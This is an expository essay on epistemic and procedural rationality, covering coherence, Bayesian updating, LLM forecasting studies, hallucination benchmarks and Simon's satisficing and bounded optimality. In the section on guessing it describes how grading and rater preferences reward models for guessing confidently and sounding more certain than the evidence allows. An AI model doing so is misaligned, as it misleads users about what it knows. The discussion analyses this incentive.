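An agent that acts sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings is instrumentally rational. Epistemic rationality is the standard for judging those beliefs. The agent's probabilities should be coherent, change correctly in response to evidence, and be accurate.

A person can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A hip surgery patient who thinks that 20 percent of people die in the operation and 80 percent survive has coherent beliefs, because the figures add up to 100. If the patient reads a large study in which almost nobody died and still says 20 percent, they have failed to update. A patient who has seen only misleading studies could update perfectly and still end up with a very inaccurate estimate.

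### What a bettor could win from incoherent beliefs

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made coherence precise in 1937 by treating a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.3 should consider 30p a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. He proved that a bettor can combine such trades into a Dutch book, which guarantees that person a loss, if and only if no probability distribution agrees with all the probabilities they stated.

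Suppose someone commits the conjunction fallacy about Linda, giving "bank teller" a probability of 0.1 and "feminist bank teller" 0.3. They sell a bettor a 5p ticket that pays 50p if Linda is a bank teller, and they buy from the bettor a 15p ticket that pays 50p if she is a feminist bank teller. The bettor is now 10p up. If Linda isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If she is a feminist bank teller, both pay and the payments cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, only the bettor's ticket pays, and the bettor's profit rises to 60p.

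Andrews uses the best available Dutch book as a measure of incoherence, the sure-loss magnitude:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. The term 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst state, and the limit on total stakes keeps that profit finite. For Linda, the bettor does best by staking half on "bank teller" and half against "feminist bank teller", which gains at least 0.1 in every state, so L is 0.1. L is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Like GARP for purchases, this test doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

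A person can refuse such bets and lose nothing. Another argument for coherence involves no betting. In this argument, the error of a probability is its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The table compares the total error of the incoherent pair with that of a coherent pair in which both probabilities are 0.2.

| What Linda turns out to be | Error of 0.1 and 0.3 | Error of 0.2 and 0.2 |
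|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A bank teller, not a feminist | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| A feminist bank teller | 1.30 | 1.28 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in every case, so it is better whatever the facts about Linda. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of judgements, some coherent set matches the true frequencies better. Coherent judgements can still be inaccurate. Giving both statements 0.9 is coherent, but the error is 1.62 if Linda isn't a bank teller.

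A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster says 90 percent on 30 days, 27 of them wet, and 4 percent on the other 70, three of them wet. The second forecaster is also almost perfectly calibrated, but is far more useful. The first forecaster's Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) is 0.21, and the second's is about 0.06.

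The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. If someone believes that the chance of rain is q but says p, they expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

### Whether language models' probabilities add up

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. They asked, for instance, how likely it was that a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy, cold, both, or either. Then they combined the answers in sums that probability theory requires to equal zero, such as these two:

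P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' answers often violated such identities, in the same pattern as people's. Sums like the first, with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, averaged close to zero. Sums like the second, with one extra plus term, were above zero, and sums with two extra plus terms were even further from zero.

One explanation is that each answer is a compromise between the judge's underlying belief and a default near the middle of the scale. In the model of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person with an underlying probability θ draws N samples from it and mixes them with a prior of strength β, so that their average answer is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). Take N = 8 and β = 1. Underlying beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 then become answers of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The beliefs satisfy the second identity, because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5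 = 0, but the answers miss it by 0.10. In the first identity the distortions cancel. (The data don't decide between this model and a rival in which random noise corrupts the samples. Answering 0.5 to everything would also produce much the same pattern.)

The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. Those models are now old, as are the ones that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested on questions about future events, but the paper's ten checks are still a good guide to what coherence involves. Some simply require that a question and its paraphrase receive the same probability, or that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Others link conditional forecasts, for example by requiring that P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(A and B). A forecaster failed a check if its incoherence was at least as bad as giving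 two rival parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning an election.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the paraphrase check on more than half of the question sets. It did better on the check for cases where one event implies another, failing on 27 percent of sets built from prediction-market questions and 18 percent of those built from news stories.

More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between incoherence and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The conditional check had the strongest correlation, reaching 0.92 on one set of questions. Incoherence on the negation check was correlated with lower accuracy on the prediction-market questions, but with slightly higher accuracy on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that some of the overall correlation arises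 because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

They also tried to use the link by building a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until no bettor could profit from them. This made the forecaster more coherent on the checks they adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its coherence on the other checks. The reverse approach looks more promising. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a model on how forecasting questions turned out, and its violations of these checks fell although the training did not target them.

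Newer models are much more coherent, at least the best of them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven on the law of total probability, which says that a direct estimate should match the one obtained by splitting the question into cases:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and estimates a 0.6 probability that the source is careful. It thinks a report has a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust its answers to be consistent, and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the model answered 0.80 directly, the gap would be about 0.34.

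The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points each. It was 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were nearly perfect when the records stated every probability and the task was a plain calculation. They had more trouble with verbal evidence about claims with several linked parts.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and showed that equal gaps can have different causes. GLM's answers mostly scattered around a coherent value as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini's answers also scattered, but around incoherent values, so asking again would not make them coherent.

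Potash's questions had known correct probabilities, so coherence could be compared with accuracy. Within every model, answers with larger gaps between estimates were further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same number differ, at least one must be wrong. A gap is still a useful warning sign because it can be measured when nobody knows the answer, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. On Gemini's most incoherent items, the estimate from splitting into cases was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku the direct answer was better on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, still had an average error of 0.34, four times its average incoherence.

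### Learning from evidence

Coherence at a single moment leaves an agent free to believe one thing on Monday and something unrelated on Tuesday. Bayes' rule connects the two. After evidence E, the probability of a hypothesis H should be

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking game to test whether models learn by Bayesian updating. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The user has fixed tastes in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, with 624 possible combinations, and always picks the best flight by those tastes. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 equally likely. After each choice, it rules out the combinations under which the user would have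 picked another flight and treats the rest as equally likely.

Random guessing is right a third of the time. The Bayesian assistant was right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45 to 51 percent and human participants from 39 to 47 percent, while several smaller models didn't improve at all.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each imitated an oracle that always recommended the right flight. The other imitated the Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong, especially in the early rounds. These are the percentages correct after five rounds:

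| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle never does. In the first round nobody could know what the user likes, so the evidence does not support the oracle's answer, and a model that imitates it learns to be right by luck. The Bayesian assistant's answer is rational even when it is false, because it is the one the evidence best supports, and a model can learn from it how evidence bears on a choice. The training also carried over to tasks the models had not practised. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37 to 66 percent with Bayesian training, and to 53 percent with oracle training.

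A model could copy a Bayesian's recommendations without having anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to look inside the trained models, as Arghal and colleagues did with the model that moved through a grid. They could recover what the ideal assistant would believe about the user at that point fairly well from the Bayesian-trained Gemma, and less well from the oracle-trained Gemma.

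The researchers then fed the beliefs they had read out into an explicit expected-utility calculation. This made little difference for the Bayesian-trained model, whose recommendations were already about as good as its beliefs allowed. The oracle-trained model's beliefs contained more information than its recommendations used. Transplanting the better beliefs into the oracle-trained model improved it, though not to the level of the Bayesian-trained one. The oracle-trained model therefore had two faults, one in its beliefs and one in how it turned them into choices, which a test of results alone would not have distinguished.

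Bayes' rule also implies that a rational agent can't expect its own opinion to move in a particular direction. If you are sure that you will be 80 percent confident of something tomorrow, you already have reason to be 80 percent confident today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, which means that today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. One can test whether an agent has this property without comparing it to an ideal assistant.

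In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Because those answers came from the model itself and contained no new information about the world, its probabilities should not have drifted on average. They did drift over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized.

Kim and colleagues trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. The effect on calibration, measured by the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, was mixed. On a set of common-sense questions, the gap fell from 0.107 with ordinary questioning to 0.067 with the new training and five of the model's own answers supplied in advance. But on a set of science questions, the gap rose from 0.125 with ordinary questioning to 0.194 with the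 new training and only one such answer. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian belief but doesn't ensure calibration.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that always gives every option the same probability never drifts, and a forecaster that assigns 50 percent to every outcome passes Paleka's paraphrase and negation checks. Pres and colleagues, who argue in *Position* (2026) that developers should train models for consistency, therefore want a second penalty for departing from the truth.

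### When guessing pays

The first stage of a language model's training rewards honest probabilities. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, which is a proper scoring rule, as *Everything Is Prediction* points out. Even so, good prediction doesn't prevent falsehoods. If a text is about to state the birthday of someone about whom the model has no information, the best prediction spreads the probability over all the days of the year. A model that then picks a day at random will almost always be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues more generally that good predictors of text will sometimes make things up.

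A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or say "I don't know", and which is better depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that "I don't know" is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes. If at least one of the possible answers must be right, they can't all have a zero chance of being right, so there is always a better guess.

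Now let a wrong answer cost c points. A guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers means that guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50 percent. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold is 75 percent. Rewarding "I don't know" also raises the threshold. If it earns *a* points and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the threshold is (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

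Many of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names several that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam. Giving such credit during training seems to work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

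A student who guesses in an exam knows that it's a guess, so the marking changes what they write but not what they believe. It is less clear whether a language model separates its answers from its beliefs. Training on a score alters the same parameters that produce all its answers, so if the training favours definite answers, the model may become overconfident. However, the oracle-trained Gemma held better information about its user than its recommendations showed, so a model's outputs can also be worse than its beliefs. The difference hardly matters to the reader, because a confident guess looks the same as knowledge and can make the reader's own beliefs less accurate.

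*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that penalises guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a refusal, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. When the firm launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

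The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The rate varies widely between models. On the questions in use until October 2026, Artificial Analysis at one point found the lowest rate, 17 percent, in Grok 4.20. In a later listing, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, but apparently still guessed often when it didn't know the answer. Its net score of 43 implies that it was wrong on about 24 percent of the questions and declined only about 9 percent, a hallucination rate of roughly 73 percent.

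A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself, since a model that declined every question would score zero. The lowest rate in the later listing, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A high rate can also accompany a good overall score. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about three quarters of the questions it attempted, so attempting them raised its score on average. Whether it should have attempted each one depends on how confident it was at the time, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

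### Do epistemic norms come down to goals?

A model that guesses when answers are marked only right or wrong is doing what AI's definition of rationality recommends for that score. The usual reply is that the score is the wrong one and should include accuracy. A more ambitious reply is that an agent with any ordinary goal already has reason to care about evidence, even without a special reward for accuracy.

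The statistician I. J. Good supplied the main argument for it in 1967. He proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, as the agent itself calculates it. The vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's two-square world shows how this works. It thinks that square B is dirty with probability 0.2. Going to B has an expected score of 18.8 and staying has one of 18, so it goes. Now give it a free sensor that shows whether B is dirty before it decides. If B is dirty, the cleaner goes and scores 18. If B is clean, it stays and scores 20. Its expected score with the sensor is

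0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 20 = 19.6

so a free look is worth 0.8 points. The general proof takes one line. For any action A and any set of possible findings e, exactly one of which the agent will learn,

EU(A) = Σ P(e) × EU(A given e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over A′ of EU(A′ given e)

The left side is what the agent expects if it settles on A now, and the right side is what it expects if it waits for the evidence and then does whatever looks best. Waiting can't be worse, because the agent can still choose A whatever it learns, and it is strictly better if some possible finding would make another action better than A.

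The theorem applies when the evidence is free, the agent expects to update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility, and learning does not alter the options or what they are worth. These conditions can fail in ordinary life. A poker player who looks at an opponent's cards may do worse if the opponent notices and plays differently. Learning the ending of a detective story spoils it. Someone at risk of an incurable inherited disease might reasonably prefer not to have the test, because living with the result could be worse than not knowing. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that evidence never lowers the utility the agent expects beforehand, so a particular piece of evidence may still be misleading and make things worse.

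When its conditions hold, Good's theorem gives a chess player, a doctor and a burglar the same reason to look at the evidence. Evidence that could not change what they do has a value of exactly zero, so the theorem gives them no reason to care about it.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects to this view in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He argues that what it is rational for someone to believe doesn't depend on their goals. Suppose you very much want to see a film without knowing how it ends, and somebody tells you the ending. Believing them serves none of your goals and frustrates one. Yet if they have plainly seen the film and have no reason to lie, you have good reason to believe them, and refusing to would be irrational. Goals can determine which questions a person looks into, but Kelly thinks they don't determine what the evidence supports.

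An instrumentalist can answer that nobody knows in advance which beliefs will matter. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that anyone with any goals at all needs a reliable way of forming beliefs, because working out how to achieve a goal depends on what one believes. A person who could disregard evidence whenever a belief seemed useless would often do so at the wrong time. On this view, believing the person who has spoiled the film is an unwelcome result of a habit that is useful overall. Pollock similarly defends epistemic standards by appealing to their practical value.

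The answer explains well why one would want good epistemic habits, or want to build them into a machine, but I don't think it explains what is wrong with a particular useless belief. Suppose a cleaner also has a sensor pointing into a room that it can never enter. The sensor shows that the room is clean, but because of a programming error the cleaner records it as dirty. The error affects only this room, and the record plays no part in anything the cleaner does. The error then isn't a bad habit that could cause trouble elsewhere, so an instrumentalist has to conclude that nothing is wrong. But the cleaner still represents the room as dirty when all its evidence indicates that it is clean. Kelly seems right that this is a fault, even if it is too harmless to be worth fixing.

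The instrumental view has trouble explaining rational belief even if truth itself is the goal. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent partly by its pursuit of epistemic goals, such as gaining information and avoiding error. That definition suits a research assistant, and if the cleaner had such goals, its record would be a failure. But suppose someone offers to teach an agent a thousand important truths if it will first come to believe, against clear evidence, that Paris is in Italy. An agent that wants as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible should accept. It may be right to accept, since the bargain is a good one, but the offer doesn't make the belief about Paris rational, because it is no evidence of where Paris is.

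So epistemic norms don't reduce to goals, though goals provide most of the reasons to follow them. The practical argument for accurate beliefs covers more of a language model's beliefs than a vacuum cleaner's, because users may ask about almost anything, and almost any false belief could lead to a wrong answer. A designer who wants to give people correct information therefore has reason to want nearly everything the epistemic standard requires, but one who wants to please them may not. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that the people who rate models' answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A model that aims at high ratings therefore has an instrumental reason to sound more certain than its evidence justifies.

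## Procedural rationality and the cost of thinking

Fitting one's beliefs to the evidence takes time. A patient who tried to read every study of hip replacements before deciding whether to have one would live with a bad hip for years, and the last few hundred studies would probably not change the decision. Anyone judging an agent's procedural rationality therefore has to consider how much deliberation is worth the time it takes.

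### A good answer and a good way of finding one

Simon's 1976 chapter *From substantive to procedural rationality* contrasts two ways of judging behaviour. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the person's goals, given the conditions and constraints they face. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough protein, vitamins and minerals, with neither too many calories nor too few. Once someone has listed the foods and their prices, there is one right answer, whether a genius, a fool or a computer is looking for it. An observer can compare a shopper's basket with that answer without knowing how the shopper chose.

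Procedurally rational behaviour is the outcome of appropriate deliberation, so judging it requires knowing how the shopper chose. (The economist Tyler Cowen uses "procedural" differently, for whether a person formed their values in a suitable way.)

The distinction matters most when a right answer exists but is hard to find. A salesman planning a round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and a computer checking a billion per second would need almost two years to try them all. For problems like this, Simon wanted a theory of efficient procedures for finding good answers instead of a theory of the best answer. He was too pessimistic about exact solutions, since researchers found the shortest tour of 85,900 points in 2006. But they relied on procedures far better than checking every route, which is a good reason to study procedures.

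More deliberation doesn't always lead to better decisions. In experiments that Simon describes, people try to predict a random sequence in which 70 percent of the symbols are X and 30 percent are 0, and they earn a reward for each correct prediction. Someone who always predicted X would be right 70 percent of the time, but almost nobody does this. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. Other people look for patterns and end up predicting X about 70 percent of the time, so they are right only about 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

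### Satisficing

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, which means looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. The hotel must cost less than $150, be within five miles, have at least three stars and include breakfast. These requirements are the person's aspiration level. They check hotels in turn and book the first that meets all four.

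This saves effort but can lead to a poor booking. The person treats a $149 room the same as a $1 room and ignores a generous rewards programme because it isn't on the list. They reject a hotel without breakfast even if the money saved would buy the best breakfast in town. They may therefore reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for $149.

Chess players also satisfice. Simon reports that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before making a move, although the number of possible continuations is astronomical. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, look at a few promising moves, and stop when they find one that is good enough for what they hope to get from the position.

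Simon also counts simplifying the problem as satisficing. He and three colleagues had to work out how much a factory should produce in each period when unsold stock carries over to the next. General methods needed too much computing, so the team assumed that costs follow a quadratic curve. This made the best plan easy to calculate, and managers had to forecast only the average value of each relevant quantity, not the whole range of possibilities. The plan was optimal for the simplified factory, and Simon claimed only that it would be a good one for the real factory.

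Some philosophers use "satisficing" to mean a standard for what is rational or right, and this standard is harder to defend than satisficing as a search procedure. Thorstad discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which someone sells a house for a satisfactory price although they could get more without any extra delay or risk. Unlike the person booking a hotel room, who accepts less than the best to save effort, the seller saves nothing and could at least have given the extra money to charity.

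### Russell's four notions of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) says that Simon's work on satisficing never produced a general method for designing agents. The paper distinguishes four notions of rationality. A computer playing chess against the clock illustrates all four.

- Perfect rationality: the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, without any delay for working it out. No real computer can do this in chess.
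- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the action that was best when it began to deliberate. A program that searches every continuation to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action. It examines exactly those continuations that are worth examining. However, working out which ones they are also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.
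- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best among all those its machine can run.

(The list varies. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give a version with Simon's bounded rationality in place of metalevel rationality.)

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality both involve maximising, but over different things:

f* = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, **E**)

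Here **E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility of what happens in them. In the first line, f can be any agent function, meaning any rule that specifies an action for every history of percepts. In the second line, M is a particular machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and l is one of those programs. Usually no program on M can produce the perfectly rational function f* in time.

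Some program in L(M), the set of programs that machine M can run, must do at least as well as all the others, so every machine has a bounded-optimal program. That program can be very hard to find. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian say they have not yet identified it.

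They do find the best program for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Suppose the sorter can either read a postcode in 1 second and be right 50 percent of the time, or take 5 seconds and be right 90 percent of the time. The best program depends on how much delay matters.

If the sorter has a known deadline, Russell and Subramanian prove that it should run the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second costs a fixed amount c, it should run the single procedure with the highest value of

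q − ct

where q is the procedure's accuracy and t is its running time. The fast way is worth 0.5 − c and the slow way 0.9 − 5c, so the slow way is better when c is below 0.1 and the fast way when it is above.

The most interesting case is an unknown deadline. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the sorter must then act on the best reading it has finished. The fast way alone is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because 90 percent of the time the deadline comes after it has finished. The slow way alone is worth 0.5 × 0.9, which is also 0.45. But if the sorter runs the fast way and then the slow way, it has a fast reading ready between 1 and 6 seconds and a slow one after that, so it averages

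0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks, whose accuracy increased with running time. At its optimal arrival rate of about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

A designer who doesn't know how often letters arrive can still do fairly well. Russell and Subramanian run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose a program tailored to the actual arrivals would have an answer ready at time t. One of the programs in the series is the best for a deadline between t and 2t. That program finishes before 4t, because the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … is less than twice its last term. On a machine four times as fast, the series therefore always has an answer at least as good as the tailored program's.

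### How much a thought is worth

The value of a computation is the expected gain from making a better choice, minus the loss from the time and effort the computation takes. An agent can't calculate this value for every possible computation, but the calculation is useful when it takes little time and effort.

Suppose option A pays 10 and option B pays either 0 or 16, with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that has to choose now takes A. If it first finds out what B pays, then half the time it takes B and gets 16, and half the time it takes A and gets 10. Its expected payoff rises from 10 to 13:

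value of finding out = (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10) − 10 − cost = 3 − cost

Finding out what B yields is worthwhile if it costs less than 3. If B could yield only 0 or 9, finding out would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A either way. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility covers the case where finding out costs nothing.

The same calculation can set a satisficer's aspiration level. Suppose hotel rooms are worth anything from 0 to 100, all values being equally likely, and checking a hotel costs 2. If the best room so far is worth r, the next one has a chance of (100 − r)/100 of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (100 − r)/2. The expected gain from checking one more hotel is therefore

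(100 − r)² / 200

which equals the cost of 2 when r is 80. The best policy is to take the first room worth at least 80. This takes five checks on average and finds a room worth 90 on average, for a net value of 80. Someone who checked 50 hotels would find a room worth about 98 but spend 100 on looking.

In this example, satisficing is a way of maximising. Simon knew that his procedures could be described this way, by taking the effort of computation into account and finding the best point to stop. He thought an important difference remained, because the problem had changed from describing the best answer to finding practical ways to reach a reasonable one. This seems right for most real searches. The calculation above requires the exact distribution of hotel values, which someone who has just arrived in an unfamiliar city doesn't know.

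Valuing thoughts one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose that finding out what B pays takes two steps that cost 1 each, and the first reveals nothing on its own. An agent that considers only the next step expects a loss of 1 and never starts, although both steps together would give a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

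A deeper problem arises when the agent could work out the answer by pure calculation. Suppose B pays 16 if the millionth digit of π is even and nothing if it is odd. In standard probability theory, a rational agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so it should be certain about the digit, and assigning a 50 percent chance to an even digit is incoherent. Savage raised this problem in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw that a person who strictly followed the theory would have to compute the digit even when the computing cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

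Good suggested a way around this problem. The agent imagines an accomplice who knows the digit of π but reveals too little to settle it. The agent can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. Bounded optimality avoids the problem more simply, because the designer only compares how well different programs perform, without requiring any program to have a coherent opinion about π.

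### Applying the cost of thinking to people

Cognitive scientists have applied the same idea to human thinking in an approach called resource-rational analysis. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths gave the main statement of it in 2020. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) summarises the approach as including the cost of cognitive resources in a person's utility function and assuming that the person's way of deciding makes the best trade-off between results and costs. A rule of thumb that looks like a mistake may therefore be the best use of a limited mind.

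Suppose a student's quick answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, a mistake costs the student 10, and checking an answer costs 1. Checking saves only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the student is right not to check. Such a student will give the wrong answer, "10 pence", to the bat-and-ball problem. Even Tversky, who did much to document human error with Kahneman, wrote in 1969 that a definitive conclusion about human rationality seemed impossible without a detailed analysis of such costs.

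The obvious objection is that a theorist can make any procedure optimal by choosing the right costs. If the procedure a person follows costs nothing, and every other procedure costs more than it could gain, then the person's procedure is optimal. This is as empty as choosing a utility function that gives the dung beetle's behaviour the highest possible score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this kind of theory with the economist Milton Friedman, who held that a model need only describe people as if they were maximising. On that view, one can fit costs to people's behaviour without asking how they decide. Simon wanted a theory that explained how people decide and predicted their decisions better.

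The remedy is to specify the costs in advance and make a prediction. If the student in the example skips the check because it isn't worth the effort, they should start checking when a mistake costs more than 20. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, tested this kind of prediction with university students in Nairobi. On several tasks, including problems like the bat and ball, they raised the reward for good answers a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The students spent about 40 percent longer but did only slightly better, if at all.

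So unwillingness to make an effort doesn't explain most of these errors. A resource-rational theorist can reply that the students were limited by what they knew how to do, and that extra time does little to help someone who doesn't know a better procedure. That may well be true, but it is a different explanation, and it predicts that teaching the students would help more than paying them.

### Deciding how to decide

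Deciding whether to think about something itself takes thought. Thorstad's example is a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The person could pick a sum, or first choose a method for working it out. Choosing a method also takes effort, so perhaps they should first choose a way of choosing methods, and so on without end. The same reasoning seems to justify each further step. Pollock found a similar regress in the idea that an agent decides what to believe in the way it decides what to do.

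Some theorists have answered with mathematics. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that the ever larger decision problems can converge on one that includes all the agent's options at every level. Philippe Mongin described conditions under which deliberating at a higher level no longer changes what the agent does. These results show that an ideal reasoner need not be trapped in the regress, but a person choosing a pension contribution doesn't face an infinite hierarchy of problems in practice. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent should at some point stop deliberating and act, by satisficing. Thorstad replies that this doesn't help, because a satisficer still has to choose an aspiration level and the order in which to examine options, and could deliberate about both.

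Thorstad proposes judging actions and methods of deciding separately. An action is rational if no available action has a higher expected utility, and a method is rational if no available method does better after accounting for the cost of thinking. A rational method can therefore lead to an irrational action. The student who answers "10 pence" holds an irrational belief, reached by a method that doesn't suit the problem, but the policy of not checking quick answers may still be rational.

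Most of Simon's followers read his definition as making an action rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation. On that reading, the student's answer is rational if the policy behind it was. Thorstad objects that the policy and the answer must then receive the same verdict, when it seems right to say that the policy was rational and the answer was not. Thorstad notes that people who see they have made such a mistake may well reply that they deliberated rationally, but they don't claim that the answer itself was rational and can stand. Separating the levels also explains why the economist Frank Knight was not contradicting himself when he wrote in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". In such cases the decision not to deliberate is rational, even though the action that follows is irrational.

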